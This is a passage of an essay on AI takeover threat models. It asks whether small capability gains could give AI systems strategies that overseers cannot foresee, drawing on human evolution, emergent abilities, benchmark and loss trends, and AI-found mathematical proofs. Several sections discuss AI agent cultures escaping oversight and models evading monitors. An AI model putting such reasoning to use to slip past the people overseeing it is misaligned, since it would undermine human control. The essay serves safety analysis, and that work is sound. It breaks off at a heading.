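Explanations of human success that emphasise culture seem to count against premise 4. If most human power comes from shared knowledge, a slightly better brain need not add much. But the same explanations suggest another way AI systems could repeat the human step. Humans pass on knowledge slowly and badly. A surgeon takes decades to train and can't hand the skill directly to a student. A developer can copy a trained AI system in the time it takes to copy a file, and the copy can do whatever the original could.

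In a simple model where each holder of a skill teaches it to one learner, cutting copying failures from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the average number of successive holders before the skill is lost from 100 to a million. The agents could benefit from this without being smarter than humans. They would have more of whatever made culture accumulate, much as humans had more of it than chimpanzees. Humans are probably near the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilisation, and for the same reason they are probably near the minimum ability to share knowledge.

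Perfect copying does not by itself produce anything new. A thousand identical agents know the same things and tend to overlook the same things. Deutsch argues that faithful transmission can hold a culture back, because ideas that discourage change are the most likely to survive intact. In Lewis and Laland's simulations, rapid growth depended on combining skills as well as keeping them. Copies of an AI system could gain variety by working on different problems, but they would then have to combine what they had learned. Merging two systems that have learned different things is harder than copying one, and written notes lose some of what the writer knows. New knowledge about the physical world would also require slow experiments.

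Agents that overcame these difficulties could accumulate facts that no human had, and use them in strategies that humans would not recognise as workable. Humans could probably understand those strategies afterwards, since ordinary minds working together would have discovered the facts behind them. A culture of agents would be at least as hard to oversee as one very intelligent agent if its members could communicate freely for long enough. But overseers could stop the agents from talking to one another, or read their messages, and still get useful work from each agent.

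## Whether ability rises in steps or smoothly

AI agents, whether single or in a culture, would be easier to oversee if their abilities grew gradually, because the overseers could see problems coming. Premise 4 of the chimpanzee argument, that a small step above humans could open new classes of strategy, holds only if there is a threshold close enough above the human level for a small improvement to cross it. If ability rises smoothly instead, each small improvement brings only a small gain. The evidence comes from human evolution and from the much shorter history of trained AI models.

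### Whether better brains kept paying off

Yudkowsky takes human evolution as evidence that further improvements to brains keep bringing benefits. If each improvement had brought much less than the one before, he argues, grammar would have taken far longer to evolve than the simpler protolanguage that preceded it, and chimpanzees would have had time to evolve a protolanguage of their own. The leading species would also have close rivals. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none has taken over by having far better poison. Humans have no such rivals in intelligence. Brain size, throat anatomy and the remains of tools and campfires also seem to him to have changed at a steady or slightly increasing rate.

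One objection is that natural selection may have begun to act much more strongly on brains once our ancestors competed mainly by outwitting one another. Steady progress may have required more and more selection. Yudkowsky agrees that selection on brains almost certainly increased, but he uses a result from genetics to limit how much this can explain. Suppose a mutation gives its bearers a fraction *s* more offspring than average. In a population of *N*, it has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to everyone, and if it does, it takes about 2 ln(*N*) / *s* generations. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations, or about 22,000 years. If later improvements had given only a tenth of that advantage, each would have had a 0.6% chance of spreading and needed nearly 220,000 years to do so. Brains could hardly have kept changing quickly with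 such low chances and slow spread, so the later improvements must still have given a substantial advantage.

Small advantages in cleverness led to considerably more offspring, which isn't quite the same as greater ability. If everybody wants the cleverest available mate, even a trivial advantage can bring many more children. Yudkowsky accepts that the evidence is weaker to the extent that this happened.

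He also concedes that if selection on brains became much stronger, we should mainly suspect that humans are vastly smarter than chimpanzees, because a lot of selection with ordinary returns produced a lot of intelligence. In that case the gap between them wasn't small, and premise 1 of the chimpanzee argument is false. Steady returns also imply that ability rises smoothly. They suggest that the next improvement to a mind will be worth about as much as the last, but they are no particular reason to expect it to open a new class of strategy.

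### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees differently. Evolution was selecting chimpanzees for success at living as chimpanzees, which depends only a little on making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Some simple changes might therefore make a chimpanzee far better at these things, and those changes could have gone unselected for millions of years.

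American cars show a similar pattern. Their fuel economy was poor in the early 1970s, when petrol was cheap and few buyers cared how much a car used. After the 1973 oil crisis, buyers and Congress began to care, and the average fuel economy of new cars rose by almost half between 1975 and 1980. It rose because engineers had started working on a quantity they used to neglect, not because they had suddenly become cleverer.

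Christiano expects AI to develop more smoothly because its builders aim at usefulness all along. He argues that a quantity tends to improve steadily when somebody is steadily trying to improve it, while other quantities can change very fast. Evolution could not optimize for human success in this way, because it doesn't select for skills that will matter only many generations later, and it acts on individuals, who barely benefit from passing on what they know even when the group benefits enormously. If he is right, the human jump is poor evidence for premise 4, at least for abilities that developers are already working on.

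Christiano's reasoning is less reassuring about abilities that developers aren't targeting, because he says that quantities nobody is optimising can change suddenly. Developers can't target a strategy they haven't thought of, and they may not measure an ability such as evading a monitor until it causes trouble.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* also locates the jump outside the individual brain. It argues that our ancestors' abilities rose smoothly as their brains grew, then jumped when culture began to accumulate and opened up a roughly billionfold reserve of unused resources. It considers a comparable reserve unlikely in AI research because each leading model already uses far more computing power than the one before. Language models have also learned from accumulated human culture from the start, so they can't gain access to it for the first time.

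### Simple gains that AI builders may miss

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who sets out Christiano's argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, finds it plausible but far from fully convincing. He splits it into two claims. He gives a probability of roughly 50% to the claim that simple changes could make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and roughly 30% to the claim that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. If the argument depends on both claims and they are independent, it has about a 15% chance of holding, though Ngo doesn't multiply the two probabilities himself.

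Ngo also considers why other animals have so little culture. He thinks the most likely explanation, at 45%, is that evolution did not select for it directly. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener, and the listener may be deceived or get nothing in return. This fits Christiano's argument, although Ngo notes that many kinds of altruism evolved despite similar obstacles, perhaps by starting among relatives. He gives 40% to culture not being much use to a species until its other mental skills are good enough, for instance because its members copy each other too inaccurately. He gives the remaining 15% to cultural skills being too complex for a species to acquire without those other skills. If either of the last two explanations is right, the jump came from how mental skills depend on one another, and a developer who aimed at usefulness from the beginning could run into a similar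 threshold.

A reply to Ngo, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, argues that 50% is much too low a probability that such changes exist. Humans did evolve, so simple changes must have existed, unless evolution was lucky enough to make dozens of necessary mutations at once. The reply argues that the important question is whether we should expect AI builders to miss such changes.

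Ngo thinks AI researchers may well miss some simple improvements. They largely dismissed neural networks, now the basis of nearly all advanced AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the networks' limits. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had seen only chimpanzees would have predicted huge gains from cultural learning. Modern AI makes such oversights more likely in one respect, because researchers choose only a model's general design, and training sets the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Researchers who don't understand those details can easily overlook a simple improvement. They may also be unable to specify the ability they want, and so train on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skill carries over. They would then be optimising something other than usefulness, much as evolution was.

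Growing computing power could make later discoveries produce larger jumps in ability. If a good idea helps more on a bigger computer, one that would have brought a modest gain ten years ago might bring a large one today. But if computing power can substitute for ideas, its steady growth will make progress smoother. Ngo's best guess is that AI has moved from substitution towards progress in which new ideas mainly help researchers use more computing power.

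People can do the parts of a task that an AI system can't, which gives some support to Christiano's view. A program that writes good code but can't test it is still useful to a programmer, so AI systems can become gradually more useful while they still lack important abilities. An animal has to do everything itself, so a partly developed survival skill may be useless to it.

### Chimpanzees and leopards

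Most of this debate rests on a single comparison between species, but *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* examines other species of unequal intelligence that live side by side. Chimpanzees share some of their range with leopards and lions, and are presumably much smarter than either. But they don't drive the big cats out or reshape the forest to get rid of them, and the cats sometimes kill chimpanzees.

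Measured by cortical neurons, the gap between chimpanzees and lions is larger than the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Débora Jardim-Messeder and colleagues (2017) counted about half a billion neurons in a lion's cortex. Chimpanzees have more than ten times as many, and humans have two to three times as many as chimpanzees. If cortical neurons were a fair measure of intelligence, and power rose steadily with intelligence, chimpanzees should dominate lions more thoroughly than humans dominate chimpanzees.

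The comparison suggests that humans crossed some threshold that no other living species has crossed. Readers of the essay proposed several, including the ability to accumulate knowledge and the ability to make weapons better than any animal's teeth or claws. For AI systems, one reader suggested potential immortality and the ability to copy themselves. The essay leaves open whether a similar divide lies between humans and future AI. That seems right, because one past threshold shows that thresholds can exist, but not how far away the next one is.

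A species can also have strategies that others can't foresee without dominating them. Presumably a leopard can't conceive of cracking nuts with a stone hammer, as chimpanzees do, and a chimpanzee can't conceive of a land sale. New classes of strategy may therefore appear at many points as intelligence grows, but some, like nut-cracking, make no difference to the leopard. Humans became dangerous to other species by inventing many new strategies, some of which happened to affect everything around them.

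### Abilities that appear suddenly in language models

Trained models offer far more cases than evolution does, and researchers can repeat the experiments. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper collects dozens of examples. Versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, got almost no arithmetic problems right until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then improved sharply. On a broad test of school and university subjects, models with up to about ten billion parameters did no better than guessing, but some with 70 billion or more did much better.

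Wei and colleagues pointed out that the scoring might be partly responsible for the apparent thresholds in these results, because a test that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer can hide gradual improvement.

Suppose each model in a series calculates a sum with a ten-digit answer. Each has ten times as many parameters as the one before and makes half as many errors per digit, and errors on different digits are independent.

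| Model | Error rate per digit | Average digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 3.6 | 0.004% |
| B | 32% | 6.8 | 2% |
| C | 16% | 8.4 | 17% |
| D | 8% | 9.2 | 43% |
| E | 4% | 9.6 | 66% |
| F | 2% | 9.8 | 82% |

From A to B, the average number of correct digits rises by 3.2, but the share of fully correct answers barely changes. From C to E, the average rises by only 1.2 digits, but the share of fully correct answers rises from 17% to 66%. A researcher with 50 test questions would probably see no correct answers from A and at most one or two from B, and might conclude that the ability appears at C, even though the error rate halved at every step.

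In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that apparent jumps in ability can come from how tests are scored. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the sudden improvement became gradual. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. They made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly too, by choosing a similarly strict score.

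This explains many of the jumps, but some of them still matter. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person. For a user who needs the whole answer, models A and B are useless and model F is worth having. The smooth error rate is more helpful to a forecaster, who can extrapolate it to estimate when models will become useful, but only if they already know which ability to measure.

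Later work found some jumps that remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On several tests, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain value, and then they began to improve, even with scores that gave partial credit.

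Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed another explanation in *Distributional Scaling for Emergent Capabilities*. They trained many small models at each of several sizes, using different random starting points. On some tasks, nearly every model either learned the skill well or failed badly, and larger models succeeded more often. Suppose the chance of success is 10% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 90% for a large one. A developer who trains only one model of each size may see two failures and then a success, which looks like a threshold. The average over many runs would show gradual improvement.

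Both descriptions are correct in that case, because the chance of success rises smoothly but each model either has the skill or lacks it. The human line evolved only once, so nobody can tell whether its jump came at a level where almost any lineage would have succeeded or came early by luck.

Forecasters can account for steep changes on individual tests by predicting scores in two steps. They first predict a general measure of capability from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it, then convert that measure into a test score with an S-shaped curve. Scores on a new test can therefore stay near zero, rise quickly and level off while the general measure grows steadily. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares this method with forecasting test scores directly. The two-step method needs some results from the test to fit the curve, so it can't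 anticipate an ability that nobody has tested.

### Trends in 2025 and 2026

Recent trends have mostly been smooth, though their speed has sometimes changed. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task AI models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. At that rate it would have reached a little under three hours a year later, but METR estimated about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Doubling every four months would have given nearly seven hours, which is within the wide uncertainty of that estimate.

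METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. As Christiano's argument would predict, progress has been fastest in the areas developers can most easily optimise, where a computer can check a model's answers.

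Composite indices combine many tests into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method that puts models and tests on a common scale without assuming how ability grows over time, and can detect sudden accelerations. A typical index gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b* and a slope *a*. The probability of a correct answer is then

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

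A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and the slope determines how quickly that chance rises as ability exceeds difficulty.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI looked for a change in the speed of progress on two indices of this kind, along with METR's task lengths and a set of unusual programming problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and compared how well each predicted later ones. On three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The programming problems showed no acceleration, perhaps because they allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, or because there were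 too few early results to detect any.

The arrival of reasoning models looks like a mild case of the oversight Ngo described. Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers is a simple idea, and training models to do this well brought both a jump in ability and a faster trend. But developers found the idea within a few years, and the jump was small enough that Epoch AI needed careful statistics to identify it. It also isn't certain that reasoning models caused the faster trend, because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration on its general index to April 2024, about five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

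Progress may have accelerated again since. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress on Anthropic's own capability index had become 1.9 times as fast since that month. METR thought AI's help with research had probably caused much of this, but had no decisive evidence. The result depends on the scale of the index, because a different scale can turn a curve into a straight line.

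Progress on tests may also exaggerate progress at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths estimated from test scores with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated lengths are 33 times those OpenAI found in its own research work and 41 times Google's. Real work is messier than a test, so a smooth trend in scores doesn't guarantee an equally smooth or rapid trend in usefulness.

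### What text-prediction scores leave out

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use a simpler measure, pretraining loss, to agree on limits for AI development. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

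The bend is sharp, but it may partly reflect how OpenAI took the measurements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI used little test text and that Ord suspects the shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. He also observes that the loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Models improved enormously over that period, so the loss did not reflect much of their progress.

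Most of that progress came after pretraining. Developers go on to use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that pretraining loss is an excellent research tool but does not depend on this later training at all. The Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists some of the figures he used, which set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's capability index:

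| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text, but o3's capability score was 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit based on prediction loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss as one another, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

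*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises two other objections from Kaplan. A company could make its loss look worse without making its model any weaker. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended.

Forecasters could extend the trend in loss, but even with a perfect record of it they could not have worked out which abilities a model would have at a given loss. Mowshowitz reports that when OpenAI published its figures, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values.

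### What a smooth index can hide

An index can rise in a straight line even if every ability it measures appears suddenly. Suppose a test contains 1,000 tasks, and each month the best model begins to always pass 20 tasks that it had always failed. Its score rises by two percentage points every month, so an overseer watching the score would see no jumps. If one of those tasks were dangerous, the model's new ability to do it would add only a tenth of a percentage point to the score.

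The formula behind composite indices allows for sudden gains on individual questions. When a question's slope is 1, a model's ability must rise by about six units to take its chance of a correct answer from 5% to 95%. When the slope is 10, it must rise by only about 0.6. Epoch AI set up its mathematics index so that most questions had slopes within a factor of ten of the median. That range still allows some questions to go from nearly hopeless to nearly certain while the overall score barely changes.

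A new ability can have even less effect on text prediction. Pretraining loss is an average over every word or part of a word in the test text, and most of these are easy to guess. Suppose one in a thousand depends on a particular skill, such as doing a calculation. A model that learns the skill might raise its probability for the right answer from 1% to 90%. If the loss uses natural logarithms, this lowers the average by ln(90)/1000, or about 0.0045. That is about a fifth of the yearly fall in OpenAI's loss before 2026. Learning a strategy that nobody has written about might not change the loss at all.

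A jump in a score isn't good evidence of a new kind of strategy either. In the ten-digit example, all six models could be using the method that children learn at school, with each model making fewer slips than the last. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat a difficult video game, *Slay the Spire*, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. One lost fight ends a run, so a moderate improvement in each fight could explain much of the change. The models might also have found tactics that human players had never tried, but we can't tell from the win rate whether they did.

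People can test for solutions they haven't conceived, as long as they can recognise success. For example, a mathematician can set an unsolved problem, check any proof a model returns, and give the model a point if the proof is correct. But an overseer who sees only the index's total can't tell whether the model earned its points with original ideas or well-known ones.

According to 凤凰网, Kaplan proposes tracking more than loss, including a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would help with the weakness in Christiano's argument, because developers would measure some abilities that could otherwise change quickly without anyone noticing. But they can only measure abilities that someone has thought of. To get warning of strategies nobody has thought of, overseers would also need to study how models solve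 problems that the models have only just begun to solve.

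## What recent AI discoveries show about foreseeability

AI systems have begun to solve problems that defeated the best human experts, and their solutions directly test human foresight. For each solution, we can ask whether experts had already thought of the main idea, whether they recognised it as good when they saw it, and how long they took to understand it. If they had already considered the idea, they at most failed to predict the solution. The solution might be incomprehensible if they still couldn't follow it after a full explanation.

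### Move 37 and AlphaZero's concepts

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Players often use this kind of move to press a stone towards the edge, but usually from the fourth line, because pressing from the fifth gives the opponent too much territory along the side. One commentator thought the move was a mistake. The part of AlphaGo that imitated human players put the probability that a human would play it at about 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply, and AlphaGo won the game.

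Everyone watching could have listed move 37 as a legal option, so people could conceive of it even though they didn't predict it. The commentator also failed to recognise it as good, but professionals soon worked out how the stone supported others across the board. They have since adopted several moves that AlphaGo and its successors favoured, including an early invasion of the corner that teachers used to call a beginner's error. In the fourth game, Lee in turn played a move that AlphaGo had rated about as unlikely as move 37, and he won.

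AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether people could learn new ideas from it in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They searched its network for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. They kept a pattern only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and a weaker version of the program improved after training on positions that illustrated it. Four top grandmasters then looked for the best moves in such positions and studied AlphaZero's choices, and all four did better when they tried new positions.

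Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that no human had, but that humans can grasp it. The study tested only four grandmasters, too few to show how well this works in general, and practice may explain some of their improvement. A more important limitation is that, before showing the grandmasters any concepts, the researchers discarded those they couldn't teach to another program. The study therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not whether they can learn all of them.

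### Methods that mathematicians were already pursuing

Mathematics is a harder test than chess because nobody can list the useful ideas in advance. In autumn 2026, AI systems solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Most of the solutions came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

One of these problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite at some moment. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, notes that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had published related results hours earlier. He and Levent Alpöge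 had built on a research programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, explains the strategy. Write the equation as *N*(*u*) = *f*, where *u* is the flow and *f* is the outside force. Start with a smooth flow *u*₁, then add a small, rapidly varying ripple *u*₂, chosen so that

*N*(*u*₁ + *u*₂) − *N*(*u*₁) ≈ 0

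The force therefore hardly has to change. Tao (2026) described in a separate post how the original flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates. The mathematician then adds a finer ripple to that one. Repeating this without end produces a flow that blows up under a force that stays smooth.

Experts had foreseen both the result and the method. Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote that mathematicians widely expected blowup to be possible and that Buckmaster and Alpöge's variant would probably extend to Navier–Stokes. On 3 September, Tao (2026) had already described a mainly AI-generated solution as increasingly realistic.

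The dispute over credit is about how OpenAI came to the method. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even if OpenAI is right and its system found its own way to the result, humans had already conceived the underlying strategy, which Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa published first. If Buckmaster is right, a human supplied the latest version of the idea too.

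AI may have contributed mainly speed and persistence. Live Science reports that about 10,000 agents found OpenAI's solution in 88 hours, which adds up to about a century of continuous work by one agent.

In November Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI heavily to prove that blowup can happen even without an outside force. They used a computer to find an approximate solution and then proved that an exact one lies close to it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes this method as one of the expected ones. In September Tao (2026) had called the search for such approximate solutions the more "mainstream" approach.

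### Old tools in new combinations

The proof of VP ≠ VNP came as more of a surprise. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both are sums of very many products, but the determinant has a shortcut. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has none. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of his conjecture within hours of each other in November 2026.

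Anthropic proved that computing the permanent of an *n* × *n* table takes at least about 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, for some positive constant *c*. With logarithms to base 2, this equals *n* raised to the power *c*(log *n*)^(1/3). Because that exponent grows with *n*, the number of operations eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*, such as *n*¹⁰⁰.

Experts already knew the main tools in these proofs. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof uses a variant of an existing theory, Volker Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, to split the problem into two cases. A standard kind of argument about matrices settles one case, and diagonalisation, which means constructing something that differs from every item on a list, settles the other. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson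 calls diagonalisation "the oldest trick in the book" and says that both companies' proofs seem to end with it. Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, an elaborate research programme that mathematicians developed to attack this question.

As far as anyone has said, therefore, nobody had thought of the combination before, but it was recognisable once found. Fortnow and Aaronson could both outline the argument about a day after it appeared, though Aaronson said he understood little of it so far. Two companies found similar proofs, which suggests that the existing literature already contained most of what was needed. The similarity may also reflect their models having learned from much the same literature.

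A proof about colouring the plane shows more clearly what was old and what was new. The problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of an infinite sheet so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Seven colours are enough. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to prove that four are not, and in 2026 OpenAI proved that five are not either. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, assumed at first that OpenAI had searched cleverly for a larger network.

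The proof had two steps and used no such search. It first showed that if any five-colouring exists, then so does one that is "measurable" in a weak sense, which roughly means that its coloured regions have well-defined areas. It then showed that no five-colouring of that sort exists. Mathematicians had studied measurable colourings for decades, but only to prove things about measurable colourings. Using them to rule out non-measurable colourings as well was new. Gasarch could separate the old part from the new within a week of the release, so the strategy was easy to recognise even though it had been unconceived.

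Another discovery was short enough for anyone to check. According to 观察者网's *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about rules that use polynomials to move every point of a space. It implies that if such a rule multiplies every tiny volume by the same non-zero factor, it never moves two points to the same place. Claude's rule moves the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (*P*, *Q*, *R*), where

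*P* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*Q* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*R* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map doubles and mirrors every volume, so its volume factor is always −2. Yet it sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0). Mathematicians had mostly tried to prove the conjecture, but it was a human, Alpöge's friend Akhil Mathew, who asked whether a counterexample could be found. Alpöge then gave the task to Claude.

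### Results that experts did not expect

In other cases, experts failed to foresee even the result. Multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers by the school method takes about *n*³ multiplications, and researchers have been lowering the exponent since the 1960s. OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October 2026, and in November proved that no method built from ordinary arithmetic operations can do better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues had often been extremely confident that the true exponent was 2. He had doubted this, but he never expected that proving the exponent was above 2 would be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture in computer science.

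Gasarch had predicted that either somebody would improve on 2.25 or attempts would fail for so long that he would suspect it was the best possible. He writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it had never occurred to him even to hope for a proof that it was the best possible. He compares this with the ancient problem of dividing an angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compass. People were sure for a long time that it was impossible, but they had no notion of what a proof of impossibility would be.

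Forecasts about AI itself have done no better. In 2022, Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. He quotes that article in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026). He had failed to imagine that within five years AI would find the proofs itself, and he says he has given up predicting what it will prove next. He makes an exception for P versus NP, which he thinks needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. His *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) compares using language models on the problem to sending many cavemen to the Moon.

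A reader replied that AI may soon do centuries of mathematical research in months, and that people have solved many problems that once looked hopeless. Aaronson now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". The disagreement is useful because Fortnow has said in advance that existing techniques won't be enough. If an AI system settles P versus NP with techniques that experts agree are new, that will be better evidence of unconceived strategies than VP ≠ VNP is.

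### Proofs that people do not yet understand

The best candidate for an entirely new idea so far may be OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even good approximate answers to many optimisation problems are hard to find. The proof was one of 372 major results that OpenAI released on 6 October. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports the first reactions of the author's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She said the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code" and called it "alien craziness". The paper cites earlier work but doesn't explain how the proof gets round known impossibility results. She found it unreadable without AI, but with AI she extracted some of its central claims that same night. She also suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

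Mathematicians understand even less about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how closely the prime numbers follow a simple statistical pattern. In November Alpöge used an Anthropic model to prove a generalised version. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading one line every five seconds for eight hours a day would take more than eight years. Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves. Tao's first impression was that the proof draws on the full power of modern work in two established fields, the Langlands programme and arithmetic geometry, so it too may turn out to combine known tools.

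The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. A cube in *d* dimensions has 2*d* faces, and you can get from any corner to any other by walking along at most *d* edges. The conjecture was that for every such shape, the number of edges needed is at most some fixed polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. Gil Kalai led an online collaboration that tried to settle it in 2010. OpenAI disproved it in November, and *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) reports that a colleague of Kalai's is planning an online seminar to study the new results.

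In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts writes that researchers had been divided on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and that most would not have bet either way. Because the disproof came with a Lean certificate, she believed it without looking at it. She reports, based on an AI model's answer, that the smallest shape the disproof constructs has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, a number with ten quintillion digits. Nobody could ever list its corners, but people may still come to understand the rule for building it.

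Experts can take years to understand a proof written by humans, so slow understanding does not by itself show that an idea is superhuman. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a student he checked every step of a proof by Johan Håstad but had no answer when his supervisor asked for the intuition. He understood it properly only years later, after helping to write a different proof. He gave up on fully understanding some other famous results that humans had proved, and Irit Dinur later found a simpler proof of one of them. Mathematicians may also simplify the AI proofs, so a few weeks of confusion is weak evidence that a proof is incomprehensible.

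In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that a proof nobody understands gives mathematicians an answer but not a solution. They distinguish proofs that a machine can check from proofs that convey why something is true. In the past the two usually went together, because no human could produce a very complicated proof without grasping its main ideas. AI can now produce the first kind without the second. This may be a loss for mathematics, but in a contest an agent needs only a strategy that works, whether or not anybody can explain it.

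### The weakness in HAWK

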